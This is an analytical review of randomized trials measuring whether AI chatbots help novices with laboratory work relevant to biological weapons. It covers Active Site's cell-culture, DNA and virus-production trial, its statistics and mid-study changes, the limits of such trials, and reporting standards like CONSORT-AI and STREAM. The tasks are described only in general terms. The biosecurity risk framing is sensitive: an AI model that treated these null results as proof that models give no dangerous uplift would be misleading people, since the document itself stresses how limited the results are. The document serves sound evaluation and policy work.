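Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI and 62.5% of those without succeeded in growing cells. The p-value fell to 0.025, but the AI arm's lead stayed at 11 people, with 53 successes against 42 among everyone and 51 against 40 in this group. The p-value fell because nearly all the people left out had failed, so the same lead came from fewer people.

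The researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each task measures a different skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four later tasks would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and neither result for growing cells would be statistically significant. Missing that threshold would be a poor reason to dismiss a possible warning. The AI arm also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. AI probably helped people grow cells, but the evidence is far from conclusive.

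It is harder to tell whether AI helped with producing the virus. People could attempt that task only after making enough progress with their cells, so even if AI helped only with the cells, more people would have gone on to attempt producing the virus. The comparison still measures the effect of access to AI, but not which part of the work AI made easier.

### Combining the tasks

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill, and moved the estimated effect for each task towards the average, especially when there was little data. For a typical task of this kind, it estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%.

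The researchers devised this analysis after seeing the results and labelled it post hoc. They compared four versions of the model and chose the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting. The other three gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The analysis is a sensible way to use scarce data, but it can't replace the registered comparison.

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into smaller steps. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, or 16 of 17 by the count in Active Site's summary. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to persist, and 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 wins in separate experiments would be. Still, the step results suggest that AI helped people get started, which the all-or-nothing primary outcome couldn't show.

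Hong and colleagues say that the pooled estimate rules out effects above about 2.6-fold and gives policy discussions a firmer basis than theory alone. They should be more cautious, because the limit is for one typical task and doesn't automatically apply to a whole project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. The trial's tasks weren't independent, however, and the AI arm did no better overall.

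### Why 153 people were too few

The researchers had based the sample size on pilot simulations, which made two of the core tasks look much easier than they were.

| Core task | Internet only: assumed | Internet only: observed | With AI: assumed | With AI: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
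| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The trial would have had 90% power if the assumptions in the bottom row had been right. Using the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%).

Even the 36% is probably too high, because it matches the power of the approximate test the researchers first planned to use. Fisher's exact test is more conservative with small counts and has only about 24% power to detect the same effect. With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed 13 for the result to be significant.

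Outside experts were too optimistic as well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them. The median predicted success rates were 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest with 8% and 16%. Virologists, who presumably knew the work best, were furthest off with 30% and 40%, though there were only 17 of them.

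The trial's result is much clearer in percentage points than as a ratio. The researchers had expected AI to raise the success rate by almost 22 points, and the experts' median predictions implied an increase of 15. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 points, which excludes both. As ratios, the same predictions are 2.1 and 2.3, and both fall within the interval, which extends to 2.62. AI could therefore have doubled novices' chances, as the experts expected, and the trial might easily have missed it because so few people succeed.

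Active Site concludes that the data give "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is true if a large effect means many more people succeeding under these conditions, but it is much less certain if it means a doubling of the success rate.

The clearest finding is that most novices using mid-2025 AI could not finish this work in eight weeks. Four of the 77 succeeded, a rate of about 5% (95% confidence interval, about 2% to 13%).

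### Which changes to the plan were legitimate?

The researchers made several changes along the way and disclosed them.

| Change | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Easier standard for moving on from the liquid-measuring task | Second day | Few people were passing |
| Lower requirement for the DNA task | Before anyone submitted a sample | The supplies couldn't produce the original amount |
| New AI models | 7 and 18 August | The AI arm was meant to have the developers' latest models |
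| Fisher's exact test instead of a z-test | Before unblinding | Too few people had succeeded for the z-test to be reliable |
| Lower threshold for success at producing the virus | After the study, before unblinding | Participants had received too little material to meet the original one |

The main concern with each change is whether the people who made it could have known which arm it would favour, because researchers who have seen the results by arm can usually find a good reason for the change that suits them.

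The first two changes are easy to defend. The researchers made them at the start and applied them to both arms, and the changes fixed problems that would have wasted much of the trial. Under the original standard for measuring liquids, many participants might never have reached the core tasks.

Changing the statistical test was also legitimate. A z-test uses an approximation that is unreliable with only nine successes. The researchers could see that total without knowing how many came from each arm, so they could tell the test was unsuitable without knowing the result. The primary outcome was far from significant on either test.

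For growing cells, though, the change of test turned a barely significant sign of uplift into a barely non-significant one. With everyone included, the simplest form of the z-test gives a p-value of about 0.042, while Fisher's test gives 0.059. The reason for the change didn't apply to this task, because 95 people succeeded at it.

The researchers chose the test before unblinding, so they couldn't have picked it for its effect on this result. If they had changed the test afterward, a critic could fairly have accused them of hiding a warning. Still, p-values of 0.042 and 0.059 are nearly the same evidence. A common correction that makes the z-test more cautious raises its p-value from 0.042 to about 0.06.

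The lower threshold for producing the virus is the change most open to question, because the task is part of the primary outcome and the researchers changed the threshold after the study had ended. They set it to match what their own staff could achieve, so it didn't depend on participants' results. As long as the blinding held, they could have known that a lower threshold would let more people pass, but not which arm those people were in. The paper's table of outcomes gives results only for the new threshold. Publishing the results for both thresholds would have shown readers how much the change mattered.

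The trial defined its treatment as access to the three developers' leading models at the time, so the new models weren't really a departure from the plan. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Both arms worked over the same dates, so the comparison stayed fair. But the result reflects a changing mixture of models, so nobody can tell from it how much any one of them helped. Pinning the model versions would have avoided this problem.

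### A covariate that came too late

The primary statistical test didn't adjust for any covariates. This looks like a missed opportunity, because scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success at growing cells. In the control arm, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly double the odds of success (odds ratio 1.95, p = 0.020). The relationship was similar in the AI arm.

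But participants didn't take the reasoning test until the end of the study, and 26 of the 153 never took it. Eight weeks with a chatbot probably doesn't change anyone's non-verbal reasoning, but tired or discouraged people may try less hard on a test. Adjusting for the test scores would also have meant guessing the missing ones or excluding the participants who had none.

Adjusting for the reasoning score wouldn't have helped much, even if the researchers had collected it before the draw. The score explains roughly a tenth of the variation in who succeeded at growing cells, so adjusting for it would have helped about as much as recruiting 15 to 20 more people. It would have helped even less for the primary outcome, which had only nine successes. Previous biology experience, a more obvious choice, barely predicted success with cells (odds ratio 1.02), probably because nearly everyone had so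 little of it.

According to its timeline, the trial also gave its "baseline" surveys in the fifth session, after participants knew which arm they were in. This hardly matters for facts such as age or education, but it matters more for questions about confidence or how useful people find AI.

### Criticism of the trial

Commentators have mostly praised the method. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes this trial and the study of novices working on computer-based biology problems as the most rigorous attempts yet to assess AI biosecurity risk empirically. Most criticism concerns the conditions under which participants worked.

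One criticism of the trial is that participants weren't skilled enough at using AI. Everyone had four hours of training before being randomly assigned to an arm, but it covered general techniques and used no examples from the study. Chatbots can examine photographs of failed experiments, yet 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Better training might well have produced more uplift. However, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, did better at growing cells, though this comparison wasn't randomized.

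Critics also point out that a determined attacker would be more motivated than a student on an hourly wage, and would ask other people for help. The trial paid a bonus for completing the study, but it blocked email and messaging and didn't let participants post questions on forums. These rules applied to both arms, so they didn't bias the comparison, but they may have lowered success rates in both, which would have reduced the trial's power. A future trial could pay people for each task they complete and let both arms consult anyone they like, as long as the controls don't use AI.

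The trial's funding also deserves some scrutiny because one funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. It had a representative on the advisory board, which advised on the design and authorised publication. Staff at several AI companies also helped with the design and operations. According to Hong and colleagues, funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run. These companies would benefit from a null result, which makes the trial's safeguards important. A public draw, blinded assessors and a plan registered before unblinding make it much harder for a sponsor to influence the findings, and the researchers have published their analysis code for anyone to check.

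### How people have used the result

There is little evidence that the trial has changed any decision about releasing a model. Searches found no government rule or release decision that cites it as a reason.

Anthropic published a risk report in the same month as the trial. The report's section on known chemical and biological weapons doesn't cite the trial, but it describes the uncertainty the trial was meant to reduce. The company said experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge, the practical skill needed to turn theory into results, matters, and that it was hard to tell how much its models would help someone through a project lasting months.

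The report instead relied partly on Anthropic's own trial, in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, while those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. Opus 4 was also one of the models in Active Site's trial, where the AI arm completed no more of the core work than the controls. The two results are compatible, because a better plan may still fail in the laboratory.

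The 2.5-fold uplift was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but the company gave Opus 4 its stronger safeguards anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. It has since reserved these expensive trials for weaker models, where the result could decide which safeguards to use. Under that policy, another null result for a leading model would change little. Anthropic hasn't followed the policy strictly. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview listed two new uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario.

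The trial had a more measurable effect on forecasters. Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

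The forecasters' median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7% when they considered a hypothetical repeat with newer models in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without.

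## What can a well-run trial still not tell a safety decision?

Random assignment, covariate adjustment, blinding and registration protect the comparison between a study's arms, but they don't ensure that the results apply outside the study. That depends on how closely the study's participants, tasks and AI resemble those the decision concerns. Researchers usually divide this question into construct validity and external validity.

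*Construct validity* is the extent to which a study's tasks and measurements match what the researchers meant to study. Suppose they want to know whether an AI makes novices better at laboratory work, and they ask novices to write laboratory plans. Even if the AI raises the scores considerably, the study has only measured how well novices plan on paper.

*External validity* is the extent to which an effect holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied legal work using law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. The result could be right for the students but wrong for lawyers, who have more experience of spotting bad arguments.

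*Principles and Guidelines* has a template for stating the limits of a result. For Active Site's laboratory trial, it would read roughly like this: among 153 novices in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, access to mid-2025 models over eight weeks changed the share who completed three laboratory tasks by −1.4 percentage points compared with the internet alone (95% confidence interval about −10 to +7). Any claim about other people, tasks or models needs more evidence.

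### Untested routes to harm

Researchers have the resources to test only one or two of the many routes usually open to someone who wants to cause harm. Hong and colleagues simplified the DNA task, gave participants a stocked laboratory and separated the stages of the work, so participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the stages into one project. If AI helps mainly with those parts, the trial couldn't have detected that help.

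A model is dangerous if it gives dangerous uplift on even one route, so a trial that finds none on the route it tests doesn't show that the model is safe. Suppose there are five routes, the AI gives dangerous help on one of them, and researchers pick one at random to test. They have a four-in-five chance of correctly reporting no uplift on that route even though the model is dangerous.

Uplift on one task can be a poor predictor of uplift on another. In the Active Site trial, the AI arm was 14 points ahead at growing cells but slightly behind at assembling DNA. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, treats the trial's result as useful evidence about other threats too, partly because models' benchmark scores tend to rise together across subjects. That is reasonable as a rough guide.

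The route in which AI helps a team of experts develop a new weapon may be both the hardest to study and the one that now matters most. Righetti points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when there is no established procedure to compare the work with.

Researchers also have to decide which version of the AI to test. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers switched off, which suits a question about what the models can do. A developer planning to release a filtered model also needs to know how often the filters would stop a determined user, which requires a different test.

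### Students instead of attackers

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they study students, professionals or hobbyists. These people differ from attackers in motivation, patience and willingness to break rules. Active Site's participants also weren't allowed to study the tasks at home, which an attacker could do.

This could bias the result in either direction. More persistent people would probably succeed more often in both arms. The AI might make less difference to them because they might need it less, or more difference because they might be the only people who get far enough for its advice to matter.

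A study can also have plenty of data about very few people. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 with science or technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, typically one each. More questions would give a more precise picture of those ten people, but not of novices in general.

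Average effects can be especially misleading when only a few people could ever do the dangerous task. Suppose 2% of people have the necessary talent, and an AI raises their chance of success from 10% to 60% but helps nobody else. The overall success rate rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. With 400 people per arm, researchers could expect about five successes with AI and one without, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The upper confidence bound on the uplift would be about two percentage points. A developer with a danger threshold of six points could claim the AI was safe, even though it had made talented people six times as likely to succeed.

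If researchers could identify the talented people beforehand, about 20 per arm would usually be enough to detect that effect. Searching for such a group after the trial is much less reliable. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that reasoning ability, biology experience or earlier use of LLMs changed AI's effect on how well participants grew cells, but with 153 people they could easily have missed a real difference.

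### What should the control arm have?

AI is now part of search engines, word processors and programming tools, so fewer and fewer real workplaces have no AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noted that programmers had autocomplete even before GitHub's Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. Uplift is always measured relative to some set of tools, and the right set changes over time.

Comparing each new model only with the last one can hide a large total change. Suppose 24% of novices succeed with the internet alone, and a developer releases four models in two years, each adding four percentage points. If the developer worries only about increases of ten points or more over the previous model, none of these releases will concern it, even though 40% of novices succeed with the fourth. Another interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus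 4.6 could miss a larger total change in the same way.

Comparing every model with no AI has the opposite fault, because it can overstate the risk that a new release adds. If the success rate is 24% without AI and 38% with a freely available model, releasing a model that raises it to 40% adds two percentage points of risk, not 16. A developer needs the comparison with no AI to know how much AI has raised the overall risk, and the comparison with available models to know how much its own release would add.

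### Help now and help later

A trial usually measures how much a model helps people now, but a release decision also depends on how much it will help once people have learned to use it. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that researchers often conflate the two, and said that people working on safety usually want to know the later effect.

A model's later effect matters because people keep using it after its release. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate by five percentage points in its first month and by 20 points a year later, after people have shared good prompts and built tools around it. If the danger threshold is ten points, the model will pass a trial at release but exceed the threshold a year later, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

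A developer that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the filters when it notices the change. But once a developer publishes the weights, the files needed to run the model, it can't recall the copies, so a safety decision about an open model should use the later figure from the first day.

Researchers can get closer to measuring what skilled users could do with AI by training participants for longer or recruiting people who already use it heavily, but practice alone may not be enough. Participants in the AI arm of Active Site's trial used anywhere from almost no tokens (short pieces of text) to 1.4 million each. Between the second and eighth weeks, they came to think AI was less helpful, while the controls became more convinced that it would have helped them. Some participants in the AI arm may never have learned to get good answers, or they may have correctly noticed that the models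 were making mistakes.

A training course cannot cover techniques that nobody has invented yet, so any estimate of later uplift is partly a forecast. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Paskov and colleagues suggest combining uplift studies with forecasting and scenario analysis when the question changes faster than researchers can answer it with a study.

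### How old are the models that researchers test?

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested LLMs on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. It measured the gap with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

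Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about a third more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Gringras and Salahshoor found a test date in only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full. For the rest, they generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Other assumptions gave median gaps from 3.8 to 14.8 points. Among 746 papers that stated a date, the median gap was 3.5 points. Most of these studies tested models without human participants, so the audit can't show how far uplift trials in particular lag behind.

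A result isn't wrong just because it came from an old model, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests. They also found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions about AI used weaker models than papers with positive ones. This counts against the suspicion that researchers mostly report AI failures because their models are out of date.

The bigger problem is that about half of the abstracts, by Gringras and Salahshoor's estimate, draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. A 500-day-old study can still be a good account of what it tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends separating what a study measured at the time from what it implies about current systems, and updating only the claims that depend on the latest models.

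### Are trials slow, or do researchers choose old models?

Several counts found that tested models are typically more than a year old. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) found a median age of 15.6 months in studies comparing models, and 91% of the models it could trace already had a successor.

Randomized trials of medical language models are often published long after the models they tested were released. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) found only 84 randomized trials among 11,628 records of medical research. For trials whose model they could date, the median time from the model's release to publication was 21 months, compared with three months for preprints.

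Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute trials' lag behind current models more to the choice of model than to the length of trials. About 62% of the trials had tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other designs. They therefore suggest choosing the newest model at registration, or designing trials so that researchers can replace the model.

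Their advice is sensible, but the evidence doesn't clearly separate the two explanations. A two-year trial that began with the original ChatGPT in 2023 would count as a study of a discontinued model partly because it was slow. The comparison among current model families also includes only 22 trials.

How quickly a result goes out of date also depends on why participants failed. In Active Site's DNA task, 56 people in the AI arm were originally coded as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used the right DNA pieces and the right method in their final attempt. As many as 12 of those 29 (41%) may therefore have managed the hands-on work, rather than 12 of 56 (21%). A better chatbot might have changed little if poor technique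 had caused most of the failures, but developers can fix wrong advice.

### The case against slow trials

Righetti says companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's eight-week trial, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Benchmarks can be rerun on a new model in hours, but repeating a trial requires new participants.

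A recent release shows how little time outside testers get. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio received access to OpenAI's model on October 26, got updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model four days later. An eight-week trial that started on October 26 would have finished on December 21.

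Critics can therefore argue that trials of this length are of little use for fast-moving systems, because the results arrive after the decision and describe a model that many people have stopped using. This is a strong objection to making each release wait for a long trial, but a weaker one to running long trials at all, because some results stay useful after the model is replaced. For instance, the control arm's success rate measures how well novices do without AI, which changes more slowly than the models do.

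Reassuring results also go out of date faster than alarming ones. If an old model gave novices dangerous help, a more capable successor probably can too, unless its safeguards prevent it. But a finding that the old model gave no such help is only weak evidence that the successor won't.

### Faster methods that researchers have tried

Short trials, such as METR's eight-hour comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, can fit into a release schedule, but they can't test work that takes several weeks, such as growing cells. Trials can also be hard to repeat. METR had trouble with its second productivity study because developers refused to work without AI.

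Researchers have also reused existing tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift* drew its questions from eight existing benchmarks. This saved the work of designing new questions and made it possible to compare novices with models working alone. But answers to widely used questions can end up in a model's training data.

Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis is another inexpensive method, because it reuses one trial's transcripts to help check whether newer models still make the same mistakes. But better advice early in a conversation would have changed what the participant did next, so the transcripts can't show how many people would have succeeded with a newer model.

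Medical researchers can sometimes also reuse patients' results. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) describes a way to do this with AI systems that predict patients' risk. If an old and a new system would have led to the same decision about a patient, researchers can count that patient's outcome in the new trial without enrolling anyone again. This would rarely work for chatbots, since two models almost never give the same answers throughout a long conversation.

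### Proposals for keeping up

Several people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want a shared library of tasks that many organisations would contribute to. This would spread the work of designing tasks and make studies easier to compare. They also want developers to guarantee access to fixed model versions, though a result from a fixed version can still go out of date as newer models are released.

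One interviewee described staggered roll-outs as an underused opportunity. A company with too few servers to launch everywhere might open a model to one region in March and to a similar region in May. Researchers could then compare how work changed in the two regions during April. This would be a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside the researchers' control decide who gets access. It would include real users and require no recruitment, but the results would be misleading if the company gave early access to its keenest customers. It also can't inform the first release, because the comparison starts only after some people have the model.

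Another suggestion is to have AI agents try a study's tasks before people do. This could be an inexpensive way to find confusing instructions or unintended shortcuts, but agents may not behave like novices.

Developers could also use trials to calibrate cheaper tests, such as benchmarks. Suppose trials of four models show that uplift rises by about three points for each ten-point rise in benchmark score. A developer could then use the benchmark to estimate a fifth model's uplift within hours. The estimate would be least reliable for the most capable new models, where it matters most, because they will often score higher than any model in the trials. A benchmark also stops being useful once every model scores close to the maximum.

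A study of how well benchmarks predict uplift has funding but was still being planned in October 2026. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a plan to randomly assign about 150 students to write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols with either a leading AI model or a web search. Specialists who don't know which group wrote each protocol will then try to carry it out using harmless organisms. This is a better measure than scoring the text alone, but because specialists do the lab work, it won't show whether the students could follow their own protocols.

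Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that developers rely on in between. Much of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is relatively cheap once researchers have recruited the participants. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, a continuous trial could enrol new people as new models came out. It would have to keep enrolling controls too, since the public's skills and tools would also change.

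Under the proposal, a model may be in use for months before a trial shows that it needs stronger safeguards. Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, and to risks that are tolerable in the meantime. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't rely on a trial six months later, so it would need the evidence before release, even if that meant delaying the release.

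## Which reporting standards apply, and who could enforce them?

Readers can judge a trial only if the researchers tell them how they ran it. A *standard for conduct* covers how researchers run a trial, such as keeping graders from knowing who had the AI. A *reporting standard* covers what they disclose, such as whether the graders knew. If the grader in the yeast trial knew which arm each participant was in, the researchers would break a standard for conduct, but they could still meet a reporting standard by disclosing it. If they blinded the grader but forgot to mention it, they would meet the standard for conduct and break the reporting standard.

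A completed checklist doesn't show that a trial was good. Reporting standards can still improve conduct, because researchers who know they will have to report unblinded grading have a reason to avoid it.

### Medicine's checklists

Medical researchers have two main reporting standards for randomized trials. SPIRIT covers the protocol, the detailed plan for a trial, and CONSORT covers the report of the results. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items for a protocol. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items for a report, along with a diagram of how many people entered, left and finished in each arm. The two teams together surveyed 317 people and then met with 30 experts to settle the wording.

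| Subject | In the protocol (SPIRIT) | In the report (CONSORT) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | How and when researchers will measure each one | The same, plus any outcomes or analyses they hadn't planned |
| Treatment | What each arm will get, what other help is allowed, and how staff will check that people comply | What each arm actually got, how well people complied, and what other help they had |
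| Dropouts | How researchers will keep people in the trial and handle missing data | How many people left each arm, why, and how the analysis handled them |
| Funders | Any authority they have over the trial | The role they played, and the authors' conflicts of interest |

Much of this suits uplift studies unchanged. In an AI trial, the "other help" would include chatbots that people in the control arm used. Under CONSORT, researchers also report yes-or-no outcomes both as a difference and as a ratio. Readers of Active Site's laboratory trial needed both, because the two supported different conclusions. CONSORT has extensions for cluster, crossover and non-inferiority trials.

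Hopewell and colleagues warn that CONSORT is not a guide to designing or running a trial, and that nobody should use it to score a trial's quality.

Both standards have had AI extensions since 2020. CONSORT-AI has 14 items, including the version of the algorithm, the data that went into it, the expertise its users needed, the errors it made and how others can access it. SPIRIT-AI covers similar ground for protocols, including how researchers will handle model updates.

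### Standards written for AI evaluation

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for the reports that developers publish with new models. Some have no counterpart in medicine, such as how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether staff disagreed about what the results meant. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Under the standard, a report that falls short on any criterion has too little detail for independent scrutiny.

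According to *Principles and Guidelines*, STREAM explicitly excludes randomized trials of AI. This is true of the 28 criteria, which cover only benchmarks, but STREAM also has an appendix of preliminary guidance on human uplift studies, based partly on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that researchers disclose:

- how they chose the task, and whether they consulted experts
- how they recruited people, and what they meant by a "novice"
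- what the sample was too small to show
- how they tried to prevent cheating, and any notable cases of it
- what AI training participants had, which models they used, and whether the safeguards were on

None of this guidance counts towards the STREAM score, so a developer could get full marks while mentioning its uplift trial only briefly.

Government guidance has a similar gap. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from a network of government AI institutes, lists human uplift studies as a type of evaluation. But the draft practices that NIST opened for comment until March 2026 cover only automated benchmarks.

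The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines*, published in May 2026, are the fullest attempt at a standard for AI trials. They cover both conduct, such as stratifying the random assignment, and reporting, such as publishing the random seed. They also sort studies into four levels of openness and reserve stronger claims for the higher levels.

| Level | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Researchers state whether they followed each open-science practice, such as registration, and how |
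| Sharing | They put the plan, data, code and materials where other people can get them |
| Verification | An independent party confirms that all this is complete, and that the code produces the reported results |
| Repeatability | Other researchers rerun the analysis, try different reasonable analyses, and repeat the study with new participants |

The higher levels matter because honest researchers make mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a finding that about a quarter of articles in fields that require data and code sharing contain non-trivial coding errors. In another project, researchers reanalysed published data from the social and behavioural sciences in other justifiable ways. They reached the same broad conclusion as the original study 74% of the time, but got closely matching numbers only 34% of the time.

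Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines makes AI research better. The paper calls them a starting point and says experts should review and pilot them before anyone relies on them for policy. It also argues against a shorter version because the guidelines depend on each other. Some of them do. Registration, for instance, does little good if researchers don't then report the registered outcomes. But blinding graders improves a small team's trial even if the team can't afford the recommended subgroup analysis.

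### What 74 trial reports left out

The best evidence on how well AI researchers follow any of these standards comes from medicine. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) checked 74 reports of trials in which patients, clinicians or members of the public used generative AI for a medical purpose. The median trial had 100 participants.

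| CONSORT-AI item | Reports that covered it fully |
|---|---|
| What the AI produced | 94.6% |
| How its output contributed to decisions | 51.5% |
| How other people can get access to the AI or its code | 41.9% |
| Errors the AI made | 36.5% |
| Human-AI interaction, and the expertise users needed | 33.8% |
| Version of the model | 23.0% |
| How researchers obtained and selected the input | 12.2% |
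| How they handled poor-quality input | 0% |

Ko and colleagues scored strictly, splitting each item into questions and counting it as fully reported only if the report answered every question that applied. For the model version, they also checked whether the report said if earlier studies had used the same version and if it had changed during the trial. Many of the 77% of reports that didn't fully cover the model version still gave part of the information. On human-AI interaction, the average report answered 69% of the questions. The strict rule doesn't explain the low score in the bottom row, where the average report answered only about 5%.

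Only 6 of 38 trial reports on tools for patients and other laypeople fully explained how the AI's output contributed to decisions, compared with all 23 reports on tools for clinicians. Laypeople are less able to spot a bad answer, so the instructions they were given matter more.

Only 9 of the 74 reports (12.2%) cited CONSORT-AI. Those nine fully covered 64.0% of the items that applied to them, compared with 46.6% for the rest. Citing it may have reminded researchers what to include, or careful researchers may have been more likely to cite it. Citing the standard made no clear difference to how well researchers reported the model version.

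Ko and colleagues argue that some of the omissions stem from the checklist itself. The items about input data suit an AI that reads scans, because researchers can decide beforehand to exclude blurred scans. But in all but one of the 74 reports, the AI was an LLM, and people typically wrote its input during the trial. Researchers can't screen out vague questions in the same way before they reach the chatbot. They can still report whether people wrote freely or filled in a template, and what filters the system applied.

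The version item covers too little, because a version number identifies only the model, and a chatbot may combine a model with hidden instructions and a document search. No CONSORT-AI item covers the hidden instructions, known as the system prompt, or settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Only 27.0% of reports included the system prompt. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which GPT-4o diagnosed four emergency cases hundreds of times. With physical examination data, its leading diagnosis was right 100% of the time at a temperature of 0, but 89.4% at a temperature of 1.

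This is a good reason to revise the checklist, but it doesn't excuse researchers who leave out information they have. Anyone who runs a chatbot trial can record the date, the model's full name and whether people used a website or a programming interface.

Ko and colleagues audited how the trials were reported, not whether they were biased, and a trial that doesn't name its model can still have a sound comparison between its arms. They also wrote their own scoring questions, which nobody else has validated. An earlier audit they cite, mostly of trials of older kinds of medical AI, found that the median trial followed 90% of CONSORT-AI, but the difference between the two audits' results could come from the scoring as well as from the trials.

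### What developers' reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly for being among the most detailed available. Of 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and seven were met by none. For example, no developer stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusions.

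One case they describe shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test. It had used an easier multiple-choice version with a single correct answer. When the test's makers used the version they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so o3 was an improvement over o1.

The three reports came out before STREAM, so they are a baseline for developers' reporting, not evidence that developers ignored the standard. Reed and colleagues also left out uplift trials because STREAM doesn't score them. No one has yet audited how well developers report those trials.

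Language models could do much of the checking of reports against a list. In Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, the best model agreed with a published human assessment on 86.5% of CONSORT-AI items across 41 trials. That model was a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, and current models would probably do better. The researchers' own assessment agreed only moderately with the published one, so some of the disagreement comes from people interpreting the items differently.

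### Why medical researchers comply as far as they do

Medical researchers need several things that other people can withhold, including publication, ethics approval and permission to sell a drug.

Journals had the most visible effect on registration. In 2005, members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered before enrolling anyone. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714. Journals have probably improved reporting too. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items. They add that this can't prove the endorsement caused the difference.

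Under a 2007 US law, whoever is responsible for a trial of a drug or medical device must usually register it within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and report the results within a year of finishing the main measurements. The earliest safety trials are exempt. The FDA can fine offenders more than $10,000 a day.

Ethics boards review clinical trials before they start, and UK boards make registration a condition of approval. Drug regulators have the most power to enforce standards, because a company can't sell a new drug until they have examined the evidence for it.

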